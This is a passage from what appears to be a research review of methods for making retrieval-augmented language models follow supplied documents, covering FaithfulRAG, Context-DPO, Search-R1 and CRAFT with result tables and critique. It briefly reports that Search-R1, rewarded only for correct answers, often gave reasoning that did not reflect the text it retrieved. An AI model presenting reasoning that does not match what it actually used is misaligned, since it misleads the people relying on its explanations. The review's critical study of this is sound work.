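| Ordinary prompt | 13.6 | 5.2 | 16.4 | 7.1 |
| Prompt that stresses the passage | 9.0 | 6.4 | 9.0 | 14.1 |
| Changed decoding | 7.3 | 14.3 | 9.0 | 16.4 |

The two interventions reduced memory errors by an average of 6.4 points but increased misreadings by an average of 6.7 points. (The paper's introduction swaps these averages.) With changed decoding, the two kinds of error combined were more common than with the ordinary prompt. Researchers who count only how often the model gives its remembered answer can therefore see a higher context-following rate and miss a fall in reading accuracy.

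FaithfulRAG instead has the model write out its memory and uses it to search the document. For the question about BMW, it would work roughly like this:

1. The model lists what it would need to know to answer, then writes a short background text from memory and extracts separate facts from it. One might be "BMW's head office is in Munich".
2. The system splits the document into chunks and picks the ones closest in meaning to those facts. The sentence about Hamburg should rank high because it is on the same subject.
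3. The model gives a first answer from the selected chunks and judges whether it is reliable. If not, it adds material from the full document.
4. The model reasons step by step to a final answer.

With Llama 3.1 8B, FaithfulRAG raised accuracy from 69.5% to 86.3% on SQuAD and from 67.8% to 79.9% on MuSiQue. Context-aware decoding (CAD) reached 71.2% on SQuAD and 72.6% on MuSiQue. With Qwen2.5 7B, FaithfulRAG had no advantage on MuSiQue. It scored 78.0%, compared with 78.6% for CAD and 78.7% for a simple prompt.

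FaithfulRAG's steps require several extra model calls, which slow it down, and some of the gain may come from the added reasoning. No step explicitly marks two statements as contradictory, so the last step relies on the model to detect the conflict and follow the text. The SQuAD and MuSiQue passages contain altered facts, and the scoring apparently treats those facts as correct, so the results don't show whether FaithfulRAG would reject a mistaken passage.

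### Training on faithful and stubborn answers

Training can make a model follow the document by default, without extra calls when it answers. Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, built pairs of answers to train on. They took facts about well-known subjects, had GPT-4 write passages containing them, and replaced names to make the passages false. Each question had a faithful answer, which follows the altered passage, and a stubborn answer, which gives the real-world fact.

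The training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the faithful answer F more probable relative to the stubborn answer S. It minimises

loss = −ln σ(b · ln[p_new(F) / p_old(F)] − b · ln[p_new(S) / p_old(S)])

Here p_old and p_new are the probabilities before and during training, b controls how far the model may move from its starting point, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. When training starts, the old and new probabilities are equal, so the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of F and halves that of S, then with b = 1 the loss falls to −ln 0.8, or 0.22.

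The table shows how often four models gave the passage's answer to questions that need one fact, in percent.

| Model | Before training | Better of two prompts | Trained on faithful answers only | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5 | 77.3 | 63.2 | 92.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8 | 32.7 | 36.9 | 69.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3 | 60.3 | 39.4 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0 | 58.0 | 24.8 | 74.3 |

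Training on faithful answers alone barely helped, which suggests that the model also needs examples of answers that ignore the document, so that it learns to avoid them. The gains were less consistent when a question required several facts. On one set of such questions, Qwen2 rose from 21.7% to 61.2%, but Llama 2 rose only from 45.4% to 54.3%, and a prompt alone raised Llama 2 to 52.0%. The test questions come from the same process as the training pairs, which probably favours the trained models.

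Bi and colleagues report that the training did not lower scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. But TruthfulQA's questions come without documents, so the test can't detect the most likely harm. Every training passage with a preferred answer is false, so the model learns to accept false text over what it correctly remembers.

The scoring also counts a response as faithful only if it leaves out the original answer. A model that gave the passage's answer and warned that it looked wrong would lose credit. Training on these pairs may therefore discourage the disclosure of conflicts that Luo and colleagues recommend.

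### Rewarding supported reasoning

A model can also reach the right answer without using the documents properly. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) examined Search-R1, a model trained to search and reason with a reward for correct final answers. Two versions answered 48.0% and 48.8% of Natural Questions items correctly. But when Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether their reasoning reflected the text they had just retrieved, they scored 68.5% and 24.1%. Rewarding only correct answers evidently did very little to control how the model used evidence.

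Zhou and colleagues then added rewards for faithful reasoning at each step of a search. They report that this improved the use of retrieved text by about 14% and the agreement between reasoning and answer by about 7.7% over Search-R1, without reducing accuracy.

CRAFT, the training method from Liu and colleagues, applies the idea to models that receive a fixed set of passages. The model writes a plan, lists the documents it will use, reasons with citations and gives an answer. The reward has four parts:

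- Format: whether all the parts are present and in order.
- Citations: full credit for exactly the right documents and half for a partial match.
- Answer: whether it matches the reference.
- Faithfulness: a language model checks whether the reasoning follows the plan, cites only the listed documents, supports the answer and agrees with the cited text.

For each question, the model produces several responses, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B in percent. "2Wiki" is 2WikiMultiHopQA, a third set of questions that need several facts.

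| Training | MuSiQue: right | Faithful | HotpotQA: right | Faithful | 2Wiki: right | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 58.5 | 56.5 | 83.3 | 57.9 | 76.9 |
| Imitating example responses | 31.0 | 51.2 | 57.8 | 83.4 | 62.7 | 79.0 |
| CRAFT without the faithfulness reward | 51.5 | 82.0 | 62.5 | 94.8 | 76.5 | 94.7 |
| Full CRAFT | 53.1 | 83.9 | 64.1 | 96.3 | 78.2 | 96.8 |

Accuracy didn't fall, and the faithfulness reward raised it slightly. But that reward added only about 2 points to each measure. Nearly all of the improvement came from rewarding the format, the citations and the answers, which a program can check without a judge. The same Qwen3 model served as judge in training and in the final evaluation, so the trained model may have learned some of the judge's preferences. The human check reduces this concern but covers only MuSiQue.

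Training CRAFT takes a lot of computation because the judge has to process every sampled response, so Liu and colleagues trained no model larger than 7 billion parameters. Models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters also improved, but one with 0.5 billion answered almost nothing correctly with the full format.

These results can't show whether faithfulness reduces accuracy when a document contradicts the model's memory. In CRAFT's training questions, the passages contain the true answer, so a faithful answer is normally also correct. The answer reward is also the same whether the model read the answer in the passages or remembered it, which is the weakness that Goyal and colleagues found in instruction tuning. The citation and faithfulness rewards should counteract this, but the main experiments don't test whether they do by using altered passages.
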